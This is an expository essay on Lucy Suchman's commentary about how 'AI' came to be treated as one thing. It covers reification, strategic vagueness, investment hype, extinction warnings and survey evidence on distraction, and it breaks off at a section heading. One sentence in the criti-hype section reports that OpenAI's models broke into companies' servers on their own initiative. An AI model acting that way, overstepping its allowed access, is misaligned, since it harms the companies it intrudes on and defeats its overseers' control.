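# Lucy Suchman's "The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI"

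## What is Suchman's commentary, and what was it responding to?

*The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI* (2023) is a short commentary by the American anthropologist Lucy Suchman in the journal *Big Data & Society*. Suchman asks how "AI" came to be treated as a single thing with so little objection, when so much else about it is disputed. Suchman argues that people have come to treat a category as a fact, and that public argument about AI reinforces this because both sides have to assume that AI is a single thing. Critics who never question that assumption may end up strengthening it.

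Suchman acknowledges in the paper's abstract that techniques requiring large amounts of data and computing power are spreading "under the sign of AI". Suchman wants closer attention to where each technique operates, what politics it involves, what it consists of and what it does.

The commentary appeared online on 8 November 2023, in volume 10, issue 2 of the journal. Lancaster University, where Suchman is professor emerita, lists it as a peer-reviewed comment piece. It is five pages long with 24 references, which is enough space to make an argument but not to present much evidence.

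In Suchman's field, a *figure* is a shared image of what something is, which people maintain by using it repeatedly. "The taxpayer" is an example. Real taxpayers want incompatible things, but politicians and journalists have talked about the taxpayer's patience for so long that people can picture a single person.

*Reification* means treating an abstraction or a mixed collection as if it were one concrete thing. A newsreader who says "the market got nervous" is reifying a huge number of trades that people and programs made for many different reasons. AI is also easy to reify. According to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), the term doesn't refer to a single, well-defined class of objects, so a speaker can switch from a technique to a product to a machine that nobody has built yet and still seem to be discussing one subject.

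Suchman uses the word *thingness* for AI's assumed status as one definite object with its own properties and powers. Suppose a hospital manager says that AI will cut waiting lists. The manager might mean software that flags suspicious scans or a program that reschedules appointments. Different companies make these, they fail in different ways, and evidence that one works is no evidence that the other does. Calling both "AI" makes them sound like a single thing that acts on its own.

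### Suchman's earlier work

Suchman had been working towards this question for about forty years. Around 1980 she began doctoral research at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), the copier company's computing laboratory in California, where some of her colleagues wanted to build machines that could hold a conversation. In a 1986 talk, she called this "a preposterous enterprise on the face of it", and also a rare chance to find out what conversation involves. The talk, published with a new preface as *Talk with Machines, Redux* (Suchman, 2021), describes the study she became known for.

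The study concerned a large photocopier with an attached computer that was supposed to act as an expert adviser to the person making copies. The user first answered questions about the job. The system used the answers to choose a goal, selected a plan for that goal, and displayed the plan as a series of instructions on a screen. Each set of instructions ended with an action whose effect the machine could detect, such as pressing a button or removing paper from a tray, which triggered the next screen. The system "understood" its users only in the very limited sense that it matched the few actions it could detect against a plan it had already picked.

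Suchman filmed people using the machine for the first time. She put them in pairs because two beginners working together will say aloud what they think is going on. She then arranged the transcripts in four columns. The first column held the users' actions that the machine couldn't detect, and the second held those it could. The other two held what the machine showed the users and the designer's reason for showing it. The machine detected only a very small part of what the users did. Almost everything that allowed Suchman to follow them was in the first column, where they read the instructions aloud, asked each other what these meant and explained what they were trying next.

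In her 1987 book, *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman used this to argue more generally that people work out what to do as they go, from the objects and people around them, rather than simply executing plans. Their actions make sense only in that situation. Even a written instruction is incomplete until somebody has figured out what it refers to on the machine and in the document in front of them.

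In their working paper *Testing 'AI'* (2023), the sociologists Noortje Marres and Philippe Sormani discuss whether the criticism still applies to systems that learn from data. The sociologist Harry Collins had argued in 2018 that AI's engagement with the internet had gone some way towards solving its problem with social context. Marres answers that "context" in such claims means only the earlier occurrence of similar words or images in the data, which leaves out bodies, materials and the presence of other people. That seems right about the word, but it is weaker as a point about what the machines can do, since Marres's examples of failure include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot notorious for its racist output, and a delivery robot that rolled into a crime scene, both of which are old by the standards of the field. Thingness, the subject of Suchman's 2023 commentary, is about what people take "AI"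 to be, and she could be right about that even if the machines handled every situation well.

By 2021 Suchman was writing as much about the image of intelligent machines as about the machines themselves. The preface to the 1986 talk describes "the intelligent, interactive machine" as an established figure in both scientific writing and popular media. Suchman argues that such a figure affects what people notice and which differences they stop noticing.

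The same year brought a case with a great deal of money attached. In March 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, under the former Google executive Eric Schmidt, delivered a final report of some 750 pages to the president and Congress. Suchman had opposed the automation of nuclear command and control in the 1980s, and had followed the commission's meetings. She responded with an essay for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation on whose advisory board she sat, about six premises that the report never examined. In an interview with Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*, she went through them:

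- National security comes from military dominance, which in turn comes from dominance in AI.
- The commission is independent. (Its members included current and former managers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.)
- AI is a coherent field of technology.
- The United States is in an arms race with China and therefore has to invest.
- The remedy for AI's weaknesses is more spending on AI.
- Autonomous weapons are inevitable.

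The third of these became the subject of the 2023 commentary. Suchman's best evidence for doubting it was a press conference by Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. By Suchman's account, he had great difficulty when a reporter asked him to define AI, and indicated that the definition was still in progress, while maintaining that AI would be everywhere in the Department of Defense. He resorted to citing the systems that recommend films on Netflix and goods on Amazon.

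Suchman told Hendrix that many people in the department don't really understand the technology, "but they assume somebody else does". She makes the same observation in the commentary two years later, in a passage that the Canadian blogger Stephen Downes quotes. There she writes that commentators, policymakers and the public "are left to assume that others know what it is".

Suchman's claim in the interview that "really AI is data analytics" has held up less well. It is a fair enough description of a film recommender, but a poor one of the language models that most people now have in mind when they say "AI". The Shanahan story doesn't depend on it, though, because an official who can't say what he is buying has a problem even if the product turns out to be good.

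### Studying a controversy

Suchman works in science and technology studies (STS), the study of how people make, use and dispute scientific knowledge and technologies. STS researchers who study a controversy usually want to know who gets to take part, what the participants count as a problem, and what everyone involved takes for granted, rather than who is right. Disputes are useful for this because they expose claims that would otherwise pass without comment. Munk, Jacomy and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond artificial intelligence controversies*, mention the failure of Google Flu Trends, a system for estimating flu levels from web searches, and the crash of a self-driving Tesla.

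They also take from Marres the idea that a controversy changes the object in dispute, which becomes "charged" with social, economic and political problems. After a crash, for instance, a driving system can become a question of liability and road law. The sociologist Michel Callon called the opposite a cold situation, in which nobody disputes what the problem is or what would count as a solution. This background helps explain Suchman's title. In her view, people dispute many things about AI, but not that it exists as one object.

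Sormani's work on AlphaGo is an example of such research. AlphaGo was the program that Google's AI company DeepMind matched against the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. Viewers saw the game room and the commentators, but not the control room or the computing infrastructure. In the documentary about the match, a publicist says that the AlphaGo laptop has to be hidden and puts it under the desk. Marres and Sormani argue that it takes work to make a large technical operation look like one player facing another, though they don't suggest that anybody cheated.

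Suchman wrote the commentary for a special issue on the controversiality of AI, edited by Marres, Anna Jobin, Christian Katzenbach and Anders Kristian Munk. Munk and colleagues, who also have an article in the issue, call it her "commentary for this special issue". Human-IST's *New publication and special issue on the controversiality of AI* (2025), an announcement from the University of Fribourg, lists it among ten contributions.

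In the 2023 working paper, Marres proposes that researchers keep describing particular situations in which AI operates, because these can expose faults in its methods and concepts. She complains that developers tend to treat such cases as ethical issues and leave the methods alone. With other colleagues, she also contributed the article "AI as super-controversy" to the collection, which drew on experts in the UK to identify the disputes worth studying.

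That article is part of a larger project, Shaping AI. *A tale of two controversies* (Poletti, Marres and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2021 and 2023 the project's researchers asked experts in the UK, France, Germany and Canada about the most important AI controversies of the previous decade, including ones that others might have missed. Many answers described what the researchers call frictions, which are incidents in a particular place where a particular system or company had caused demonstrable trouble. These didn't fit the textbook picture of experts disagreeing in public. Another large group of answers named a general-purpose technology, large language models such as ChatGPT. In spring 2023 the project also gathered around 35 British experts from science, government, industry, activism and the arts to discuss its findings on the UK.

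The frictions are encouraging for Suchman because they suggest that people who know the subject can talk about AI without treating it as a single thing, at least when asked for cases.

Her commentary still fits awkwardly in the collection. If arguing about AI helps to maintain the idea that AI is a thing, a special issue on AI controversies risks doing the same. The editors seem to have some sympathy with this concern. They subtitled their introduction "The controversy is not the situation", and Human-IST describes them as wanting to connect disputes about AI with the social frictions and political tensions that these disputes can conceal as well as amplify. A later preprint, *Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism*, criticizes the project on different grounds, arguing that public engagement with AI is better understood as displaced political conflict than as a controversy about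 science and technology. If so, consulting experts may be the wrong place to start.

### The arguments of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by the time Suchman's commentary appeared it was hard to avoid the subject. In *Bullshit Genres*, a 2023 lecture, the anthropologist Ilana Gershon noted the op-eds, the endless small talk and the Hollywood writers' strike. AI had previously entered many people's lives "in dribs and drabs", as she put it. People who meet a spam filter one year and a route planner the next have little reason to think of them as one thing, but ChatGPT gave people a single product to associate with all these technologies. The attention probably helped to pay for the technology as well. McKelvey, Redden and colleagues (2024), in *(Un)stable diffusions*, doubt that the big AI firms could have afforded the computing costs without the hype and hope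 around it.

Two public appeals shaped the debate. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. On 30 May, a one-sentence statement listed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

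Critics answered both quickly. In PopSci's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres said that supporters of longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, had promoted human-level AI as a saviour and so created the problem that now worried them. In PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the May statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and complained that it drew attention away from "the concrete harms of AI today".

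The signatories worry about a risk "from AI" and Baker about harms "of AI", so they use the same term despite agreeing on very little. This is roughly the pattern Suchman describes, although Baker is not a clean example because Baker also mentions exploited labour, stolen data and the consumption of resources. Those complaints concern particular companies and practices, which are what Suchman wants critics to examine.

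Neither Suchman's abstract nor the passages of the commentary quoted by Downes and by Munk and colleagues mention extinction. The quoted passages deal with what "AI" refers to and who gains from leaving it vague. The closest any of this material comes to that spring's disputes is a question highlighted by Munk and colleagues. Suchman would like people to ask first what problem these technologies are supposed to solve, and "according to whom?"

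## How does the argument work, and where can it be challenged?

Put in order, the claims in Suchman's commentary form an argument with six steps:

1. "AI" is a label for whichever computational techniques dominate at the moment. At present these extract statistical correlations from large datasets.
2. The word seems to refer to something specific but escapes definition. This vagueness is strategic, in that it serves the people who promote AI.
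3. The category hardens until people treat it as a fact. Something similar happens inside the techniques, which sort data into classes.
4. A stable figure of AI makes it easier to attract investment in the techniques.
5. Disputes about what AI will do reinforce the belief that it exists and that it acts.
6. Critics should therefore unsettle the figure, because criticism that leaves it alone may help to reproduce it.

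Steps 1 and 2 closely follow Suchman's wording in passages that Downes quotes. Steps 4, 5 and 6 paraphrase the abstract. In step 3, Suchman writes that hardening is central to AI's "constituent techniques and technologies", but the explanation about sorting data into classes is a reconstruction. The order of the steps and the idea that each supports the next are also reconstructions.

Steps 1 and 2 are in tension. Suchman says that the term escapes definition, yet step 1 comes close to defining it, and Downes calls the passage a "great definition". If most of what people call AI extracts correlations from data, these systems have something substantial in common. Suchman's best reply is probably that she is describing only the "currently dominant" techniques. The photocopier adviser she studied at PARC counted as AI in the 1980s, but it didn't learn from data. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial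 Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) finds that the term was already loose when it was introduced. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined it in a 1955 funding proposal that covered programming languages, computational complexity, neural networks and machines that improve themselves. The term has stayed in use while the techniques have changed several times, so it probably doesn't name any particular set of them.

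### Verran, Lévi-Strauss and Whitehead

The phrase "hardening of the categories" comes from a dispute over land. Verran's *Re-imagining land ownership in Australia* (1998) describes a seven-hour meeting in 1994 between Aboriginal people of Cape York, in Queensland, and pastoralists who grazed cattle on leased land there. Both groups wanted the law to let their titles coexist. The pastoralists had trouble imagining how, because they thought of land as a measured area from which its owner can exclude others. A judge had relied on the same idea more than twenty years earlier, when he ruled that the Yolngu clans of northern Australia did not own their land. The clans excluded outsiders only from certain sites, so he found it easier to describe a clan as belonging to its land than the other way round.

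Verran jokes that the pastoralists, like other modern people, have "an advanced case of hardening of the categories". Surveyors, mapmakers and title offices have maintained one kind of ownership for so long that it looks like a fact about the land. Her remedy, which she calls a thought experiment, is to redescribe a cattle station as a homestead with its yards and sheds, some outlying huts and watering holes, and broad grazing land around them. This description resembles Yolngu ownership, in which the importance of particular sites spreads to the country around them, so it would give the pastoralists and the Yolngu something to negotiate about.

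Verran's article only partly supports Suchman. Verran never suggests that a hardened category is unreal, and she accepts that land titles have agency, provided people remember the work that keeps them in force. On that view, saying that AI acts isn't necessarily a mistake just because people made the category "AI". Verran also offers a replacement for the category she criticizes, which is more than step 6 requires of critics.

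Suchman's reference list also includes the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss and the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, and the ideas of both fit her argument. Neither appears in the abstract or in the passages that others quote, so any account of how she uses them is a guess.

In his 1950 introduction to the work of Marcel Mauss, Lévi-Strauss discussed *mana*, a Pacific islands word for a power that almost anything can have. He treated it as a *floating signifier*, a word with no fixed content, so it can take on whatever meaning the situation requires. He compared it to the French *truc* and *machin*, roughly "thingummy". This fits step 2 well, except that nobody profits from a word like "thingummy", and Lévi-Strauss thought people everywhere need such words.

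Whitehead's *fallacy of misplaced concreteness*, from *Science and the Modern World* (1925), is much the same mistake as reification. His main example was the physicists' picture of matter as particles that each occupy one place at one instant. Whitehead accepted that this picture had been very useful to physics, but he objected to taking it for a full description of nature. *Human Consciousness and Machine Intelligence* applies the phrase to a similar move, from modelling the world as information processing to saying that it is nothing else. Applied to "AI", the complaint is fairly mild. A university can have a department of AI without committing the fallacy, but someone who asks how accurate AI is does commit it.

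### "AI rejected the applicant"

An example shows what Suchman's advice involves. Suppose a supermarket chain buys a screening program from a software vendor. The vendor trained a model on ten years of the chain's job applications, labeling each by whether a manager had hired the applicant. The model scores every new application from 0 to 100, and the chain's head of recruitment has decided that nobody will read those below 50. One application scores 41, and the program sends a refusal overnight. The applicant tells a friend that AI rejected the application.

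The longer description includes decisions that the short one leaves out. Somebody chose the cutoff, and with a cutoff of 40 a person would have read this application. Somebody also used "hired" as a stand-in for "good at the job". This is the kind of hardening that step 3 places inside the techniques. Managers made choices over ten years, some of them perhaps prejudiced, and the model now treats the result as a quality that applicants have or lack.

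The applicant also knows whom to ask, though they may not get an answer. Bender draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who identified four things that obscure responsibility when organisations use software: many people work on it, licences deny liability, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and people tend to blame the computer. Rewriting the sentence helps with the last of these. It does little about the number of people involved, and could even make that a better excuse, since the vendor can blame the chain's cutoff and the chain can blame the vendor's model.

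The longer description also leaves things out. If thirty employers bought the same program, the applicant might get thirty refusals for the same reason, and an account of one supermarket chain won't show this. It also won't explain why the score was 41 and not 55, and perhaps nobody at either company could. "AI rejected the applicant" is a bad sentence, but it does convey that no person considered the application.

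### Is the vagueness strategic?

Many useful words are vague. "Medicine" has no exact boundary, for example, and few people think drug companies are responsible for that. Step 2 therefore needs evidence that vagueness about AI benefits its promoters.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, give a detailed account of how it might. Words commonly have several related meanings, a property called *polysemy*. They call polysemy strategic when people exploit it for money, persuasion or ideology. One way to do this is what they call "glosslighting", in which a speaker gives a familiar word a narrow technical sense, lets the audience understand it in its usual sense, and retreats to the technical sense when challenged.

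One of their examples is a paper by Wei and colleagues on "chain-of-thought" prompting, which gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues leave open whether the network is actually reasoning, but they state in their title that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". This is decent evidence, because the paper uses both senses and has the bolder one in its title, the part that most people read.

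That evidence concerns "reasoning", though, and "AI" may work differently. In a footnote, LaCroix and colleagues distinguish strategic polysemy, in which a word has several plausible meanings that speakers can switch between, from floating signifiers, whose meaning is indeterminate. They refer readers to Suchman for the latter. Speakers can't fall back on a narrow sense of a word if it has no definite meaning.

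They also use "strategic" in a weak sense, which requires a foreseeable misleading effect that institutions reward, but no intent to mislead. This makes the claim easier to defend but much harder to test, since most vague words in a profitable industry would probably qualify. Even deliberate ambiguity isn't always sinister. In *Polysemy and the Law*, Hemel (2023) argues that lawmakers can serve public as well as private interests by giving a term a legal meaning that differs from its everyday one. In the blog post *Polysemy, power and ethics in AI discourse*, the linguist Brigitte Nerlich argues that double meanings often lead to shared laughter between equals, but allow manipulation when the more powerful party knows both meanings and the weaker one doesn't.

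If the vagueness is strategic, it should vary with what people stand to gain. Suchman's argument would be stronger if a company talked about "AI" to investors and "a statistical model" in court, or if its marketing staff had an exact term available and avoided it. If engineers with nothing to sell were just as vague, ordinary vagueness would be the better explanation.

The history partly supports Suchman's argument. Bender says, as do LaCroix and colleagues, that McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence" partly to attract funding and partly to separate his project from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. But choosing an attractive name isn't the same as keeping its meaning vague. General Shanahan, who struggled to define AI for a reporter, is an ambiguous case. He had a programme to promote, but he sounds more confused than deliberately vague.

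### Do disputes keep AI in existence?

LaCroix and colleagues are more helpful on step 5. They point out that anyone can say that language models "hallucinate", meaning that they produce false statements, without explaining the word. Someone who denies it because hallucination requires perception, which a language model lacks, has to explain much more, or listeners will think they are praising the model's accuracy. "AI will take our jobs" works in the same way. It is much easier to reply "No, it won't" than "there is no single thing that could", so people mostly end up arguing about what AI will do.

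But disputes can also end belief in their object. Eighteenth-century chemists argued about phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly gave off. Metals turned out to gain weight when heated in air, and some defenders of phlogiston suggested that it had negative weight. Within a few decades, arguments about its properties had led most chemists to give it up. If step 5 held for every controversy, those arguments should have entrenched phlogiston instead. Disputes probably entrench an object only when no result could count against its existence. That may well be true of AI, since when a system fails, people tend to say that AI isn't good enough yet rather than conclude that it doesn't exist.

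### One technology or many?

Bender argues directly that the technologies people call AI are "all separate systems" and, even where they share components, "all purpose-built". Her examples include programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of faces, and generate text or images. She argues that putting them all under one name creates the illusion of one thing that can learn flexibly.

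That was a good description for most of the field's history, but it doesn't fit the general-purpose models of 2026. A single model can now translate a letter, transcribe a recording, describe a photograph, and write and test a program. Bender distinguishes three kinds of generality: a system may work on data it hasn't seen before, one type of algorithm may suit many tasks even though each system trained with it does only one, or an algorithm may learn as flexibly as people do. Her list omits a single trained model that does many tasks without learning the way people do.

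Suchman would probably reply that language models are "only manipulating linguistic form", and that users supply the appearance of understanding. But she would then be conceding the point about unity, because if translation, programming and conversation all come from one process in one model, they come from a single technology, however little one thinks of it. The model's usefulness also doesn't always depend on how users see it, since a program that passes its tests works whether or not anyone believes the model understood what it wrote.

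*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* distinguishes between two kinds of indeterminacy. People may lack agreed criteria for calling something AI, and there may be no unified kind of technology behind the word. General-purpose models are a reason to think that part of what people call AI does form a unified kind. But they don't settle the criteria, and they may have made the confusion worse by giving people a typical example of AI that a film recommender doesn't resemble.

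Much of the case for disunity survives. A general-purpose model is still a particular model, with a maker and a version number, and it isn't the same as "AI". Companies also build it into products that differ in their instructions, the data they can reach and what they may do without permission. Suppose the supermarket's vendor had instead instructed a general-purpose model to look for reliable people. The wording of that instruction would then matter a great deal, rather than the ten years of hiring records, but the chain would still have chosen the cutoff.

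The bigger change is in how much we can learn about one use from evidence about another. A fault in a hospital's scan reader might be a reason to distrust its scheduling program if both run on the same model, but not if they are separate systems.

*Artificial Intelligence as Monism* (2026) goes to the opposite extreme from Bender. It treats the long failure to define AI as a sign that nobody can meaningfully divide AI into data, algorithms and architectures, because these are aspects of a single underlying reality that AI is meant to model. This doesn't follow, because separate things can represent the same reality, as twenty maps can show the same city. Still, the preprint slightly undercuts Suchman's title, because AI's thingness is no longer quite uncontroversial if people have started to defend it explicitly.

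### Why investors pay

In the abstract, Suchman says that a stable figure "enables" investment, which is a weaker claim than saying it causes investment. The obvious rival explanation is that investors put money into technology that works and sells. People who pay for a chatbot every month are presumably buying what it does, whatever they take "AI" to mean. McKelvey and colleagues suspect that firms needed hype to pay for their computing, but this is easier to believe of the years before those firms had a popular product.

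Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, also became dominant for commercial reasons that have nothing to do with the word "AI". The podcast Voices of VR quotes the journalist Karen Hao, who says deep learning can be very profitable without being perfectly accurate and pays off fast enough to suit corporate planning. She adds that firms can adapt it to many settings without specialist knowledge, and that it favours those with the most data.

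Voices of VR also relays the writer Ed Zitron's sceptical view of AI revenue. In June 2026 he put the share that comes from OpenAI and Anthropic at 89 per cent or more. He also reported that a $200 monthly Anthropic subscription can cover $8,000 worth of use. The $8,000 is the price of the same use through Anthropic's developer service, not necessarily what it costs the company, so the gap is less serious than it sounds. The concentration of revenue matters more for step 4. If two companies earn nearly all the money, an investor who backs some other "AI" business because of their success is relying on the category. Bender makes the same point about sellers, arguing that the shared label lets salespeople use the effect of chatbots to promote unrelated products.

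Total investment figures can't show how often this happens. Bender cites a report that AI firms received 64 per cent of US start-up funding in the first half of 2025, but that share depends on which start-ups are classed as AI firms. Comparing similar companies with and without the AI label would be more informative.

The figure of AI can matter more when investors form expectations. They also pay for sales a company hasn't made yet, so they need some belief about where the technology is going. That belief may be correct, but they can't derive it from current sales alone.

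Cory Doctorow, whom Voices of VR also quotes, describes a crude way of forming such expectations, which he attributes to the bank Morgan Stanley. In his example, the 32,000 radiologists in the United States earn an average of $360,000 each. If employers would pay 80 per cent of the combined amount for software that did the job, the market would be worth about $9.2 billion. Repeating the calculation for every job that AI might do gives a total of $16 trillion. The total would be the same if a different company made each product, but it is much more useful as advertising for a company that says it is building one system to do all the jobs.

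In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) examine AI as a "mobilising political concept" in the public statements of influential technology commentators. The phrase fits this use of "AI", but the commentators' statements alone can't show why investors paid.

In *What is AI criticism for?*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan makes a related point about the people who use language models. He thinks that if all academics had rejected the models immediately, it would have made little difference even in universities, because students weren't waiting for their lecturers' approval. Companies offered the models as online services, often with a free version, and people heard about them from each other. Carrigan concludes that different stories about AI are perhaps necessary for a different outcome but "certainly not sufficient". When he posted the argument,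 he warned that he wasn't sure he still stood by it.

If Carrigan is right, step 6 may achieve less than critics hope. He compares AI with social media, where many users can explain how the platforms manipulate their attention and still keep posting. Someone could likewise agree with all of Suchman's commentary and still ask ChatGPT to write a cover letter. Suchman doesn't promise that unsettling the figure of AI would slow the technology down.

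## Do AI hype and warnings of extinction depend on treating AI as one thing?

Like Suchman, Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, argues that critics of a technology can end up promoting it. He called this *criti-hype* in a 2021 essay. Hype is made up of claims that go beyond the evidence and attract money, attention or authority. In criti-hype, a critic believes the promoters' claims about what a technology can do, but says the effects will be bad instead of good. If a firm falsely claims that its adverts can make anyone buy anything, a critic who warns that the adverts are destroying free will has accepted that claim. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the term to predictions that a future machine will fire nuclear weapons or turn everyone into paperclips.

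A critic can exaggerate what a technology can do, as Vinsel describes, without treating AI as one thing, as Suchman describes, and the reverse is also possible. For example, someone who warns that a worthless lie detector will end privacy exaggerates what one product can do but makes no claim about AI in general. Someone who says that AI is useless still treats it as one thing, despite rejecting all the promoters' claims.

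Criti-hype also stops being the right word when the promoters' claims come true. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into companies' servers on their own initiative. A warning in 2021 that software would soon do this might have looked like criti-hype. Suchman's objection still applies in such cases, because an accurate warning can treat AI as one thing, but this also makes her objection harder to test than a charge of criti-hype.

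In a 2024 follow-up (summarized in Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*), Vinsel complained that researchers publicly condemn the harms of technology and then study whatever is newest and most hyped, even if hardly anyone uses it yet. The complaint applies less to research on chatbots now that so many people use them.

Sramek and Yatani (2025), in *Research as Resistance*, argue that talk of machines escaping human control, and even calls for regulation, can attract attention and investment to AI. They observe that academic papers on generative AI multiplied while OpenAI's valuation soared, but a popular product could explain both. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a more direct case. It warned of "existential risks to humanity" in its stock-market filing, according to a Reuters headline from September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic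 Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that it raised more than $81 billion in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The warning plainly didn't scare investors off, but it may not have attracted them either, since US companies have to disclose serious risks when they sell shares.

### Who leads the warnings?

Sasha Luccioni and Travis LaCroix give the most developed recent version of the argument in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, from November 2026. They start from three kinds of indeterminacy in "AI": what people use the word to refer to (referential), what counts as AI (conceptual) and whether a single kind of technology lies behind the word (ontological). None of these implies the others. For instance, doctors might agree on a test for a syndrome and later find that the syndrome covers four unrelated diseases.

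The word "AI" has no settled referent, which is easy to see at protests, where Luccioni and LaCroix found placards about killer robots, surveillance cameras and the water that chatbots use. They add that the word conveys a strong value judgment even when its meaning is unclear. Calling a product AI suggests that it is sophisticated and perhaps that it acts for itself.

Luccioni and LaCroix then turn to the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of *moral panics*. In Cohen's model, the media exaggerate a small incident, public figures denounce a group of "folk devils", experts propose remedies, and the authorities bring in measures that outlast the panic. Luccioni and LaCroix think fear of AI follows this pattern with two changes. The people raising the alarm are mainly the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The folk devil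 is usually a marginalized group, but here it is an imaginary, superhuman version of the companies' own software.

They argue that this inverted panic helps the companies because a product that could destroy civilization must be powerful and therefore valuable. It can also lead to licensing rules that large firms can afford and small ones can't. Protesters who attack AI as a menace with a will of its own strengthen the image the companies promote.

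That is very close to Suchman's conclusion. Luccioni and LaCroix don't cite her here, but they knew her work, because they cite it in their paper on strategic polysemy. They also go further than she does by saying who leads the panic and who profits.

Luccioni and LaCroix's examples of protest don't fit their argument very well. They report that New York State has paused new hyperscale data centres and that Thailand has put 49 projects on hold, partly because of local opposition. The opponents may be unclear about what AI is, but they know which data centres they oppose, and it is hard to see how a company benefits from being unable to build them.

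The claim about who leads the warnings is also doubtful. In their own introduction, Luccioni and LaCroix mention warnings from "some of the field's most revered researchers" and open letters with thousands of signatures. In 2013, before OpenAI existed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing about *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People in the industry have also argued the other side. A vice president at Google, for example, co-wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay against making extinction by AI a global priority.

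A better test came with *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale. According to its signatories, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and uses "safety branding" to court investors. They conclude that it isn't a safe AI company. Luccioni and LaCroix make much the same accusation, but Hiscott and Hendrycks, writing in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, say that the center, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement, led this effort. The center's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says only that it joined a coalition. So at least some people who warn about extinction also object when companies use such warnings as marketing.

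The list of more than 1,000 signatories is less useful as a count of outsiders who fear extinction. In *'Not a safe AI company'*, Constantin (2026) names among the signatories Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. A co-founder of Elon Musk's company xAI also signed. Some of these people may simply dislike Anthropic or compete with it. But Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed too, and his organisation was warning about superhuman AI long before there was an industry to promote. Company leaders have given the warnings a lot of publicity, but they didn't invent them and can't control who people use them against.

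### Do the warnings distract?

Critics often say both that talk of existential risk invents a single agent called AI and that it distracts people from present harms. These claims need different evidence. Showing that a warning rests on a confusion doesn't show that it distracts anyone, and an accurate warning could still distract people.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues set out the argument that warnings of extinction are a distraction in their essay. Governments can pass only so many laws, researchers have limited time, and people take cues from each other about what deserves attention. Rules designed for a runaway superintelligence might also do harm. For example, restricting the open release of models could make sense if one fears that a model will escape, but it could make AI systems less transparent and protect monopolies. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar*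 discusses, similarly urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this in three survey experiments during 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

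Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If such headlines distract, they should also have lowered the ratings of immediate harms. Compared with the control group, those ratings changed as follows:

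| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the 0.18 increase remained clearly significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. The fall of 0.42 in Study 2, the only result that looks like distraction, just missed the usual threshold. It didn't recur in Study 3, where the published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall that large is unlikely, at least among Americans like those in the third sample. In all groups, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

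The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes this to mean that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because Hoes and Gilardi measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, and people filling in a survey can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them. A legislature with time for one bill has to choose, and legislatures were a large part of what worried Richards and colleagues.

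The experiments also can't be used to test whether Suchman is right, because Hoes and Gilardi asked participants what "AI" will cause. In the second study they did ask how powerful participants thought AI was, which is closer to Suchman's concern, but they focus on the other ratings in their article.

Warnings of extinction may not hold people's attention well enough to distract them much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings haven't produced sustained public pressure for regulation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and conclude that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more than messages about extinction do.

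### Do the warnings invent an agent?

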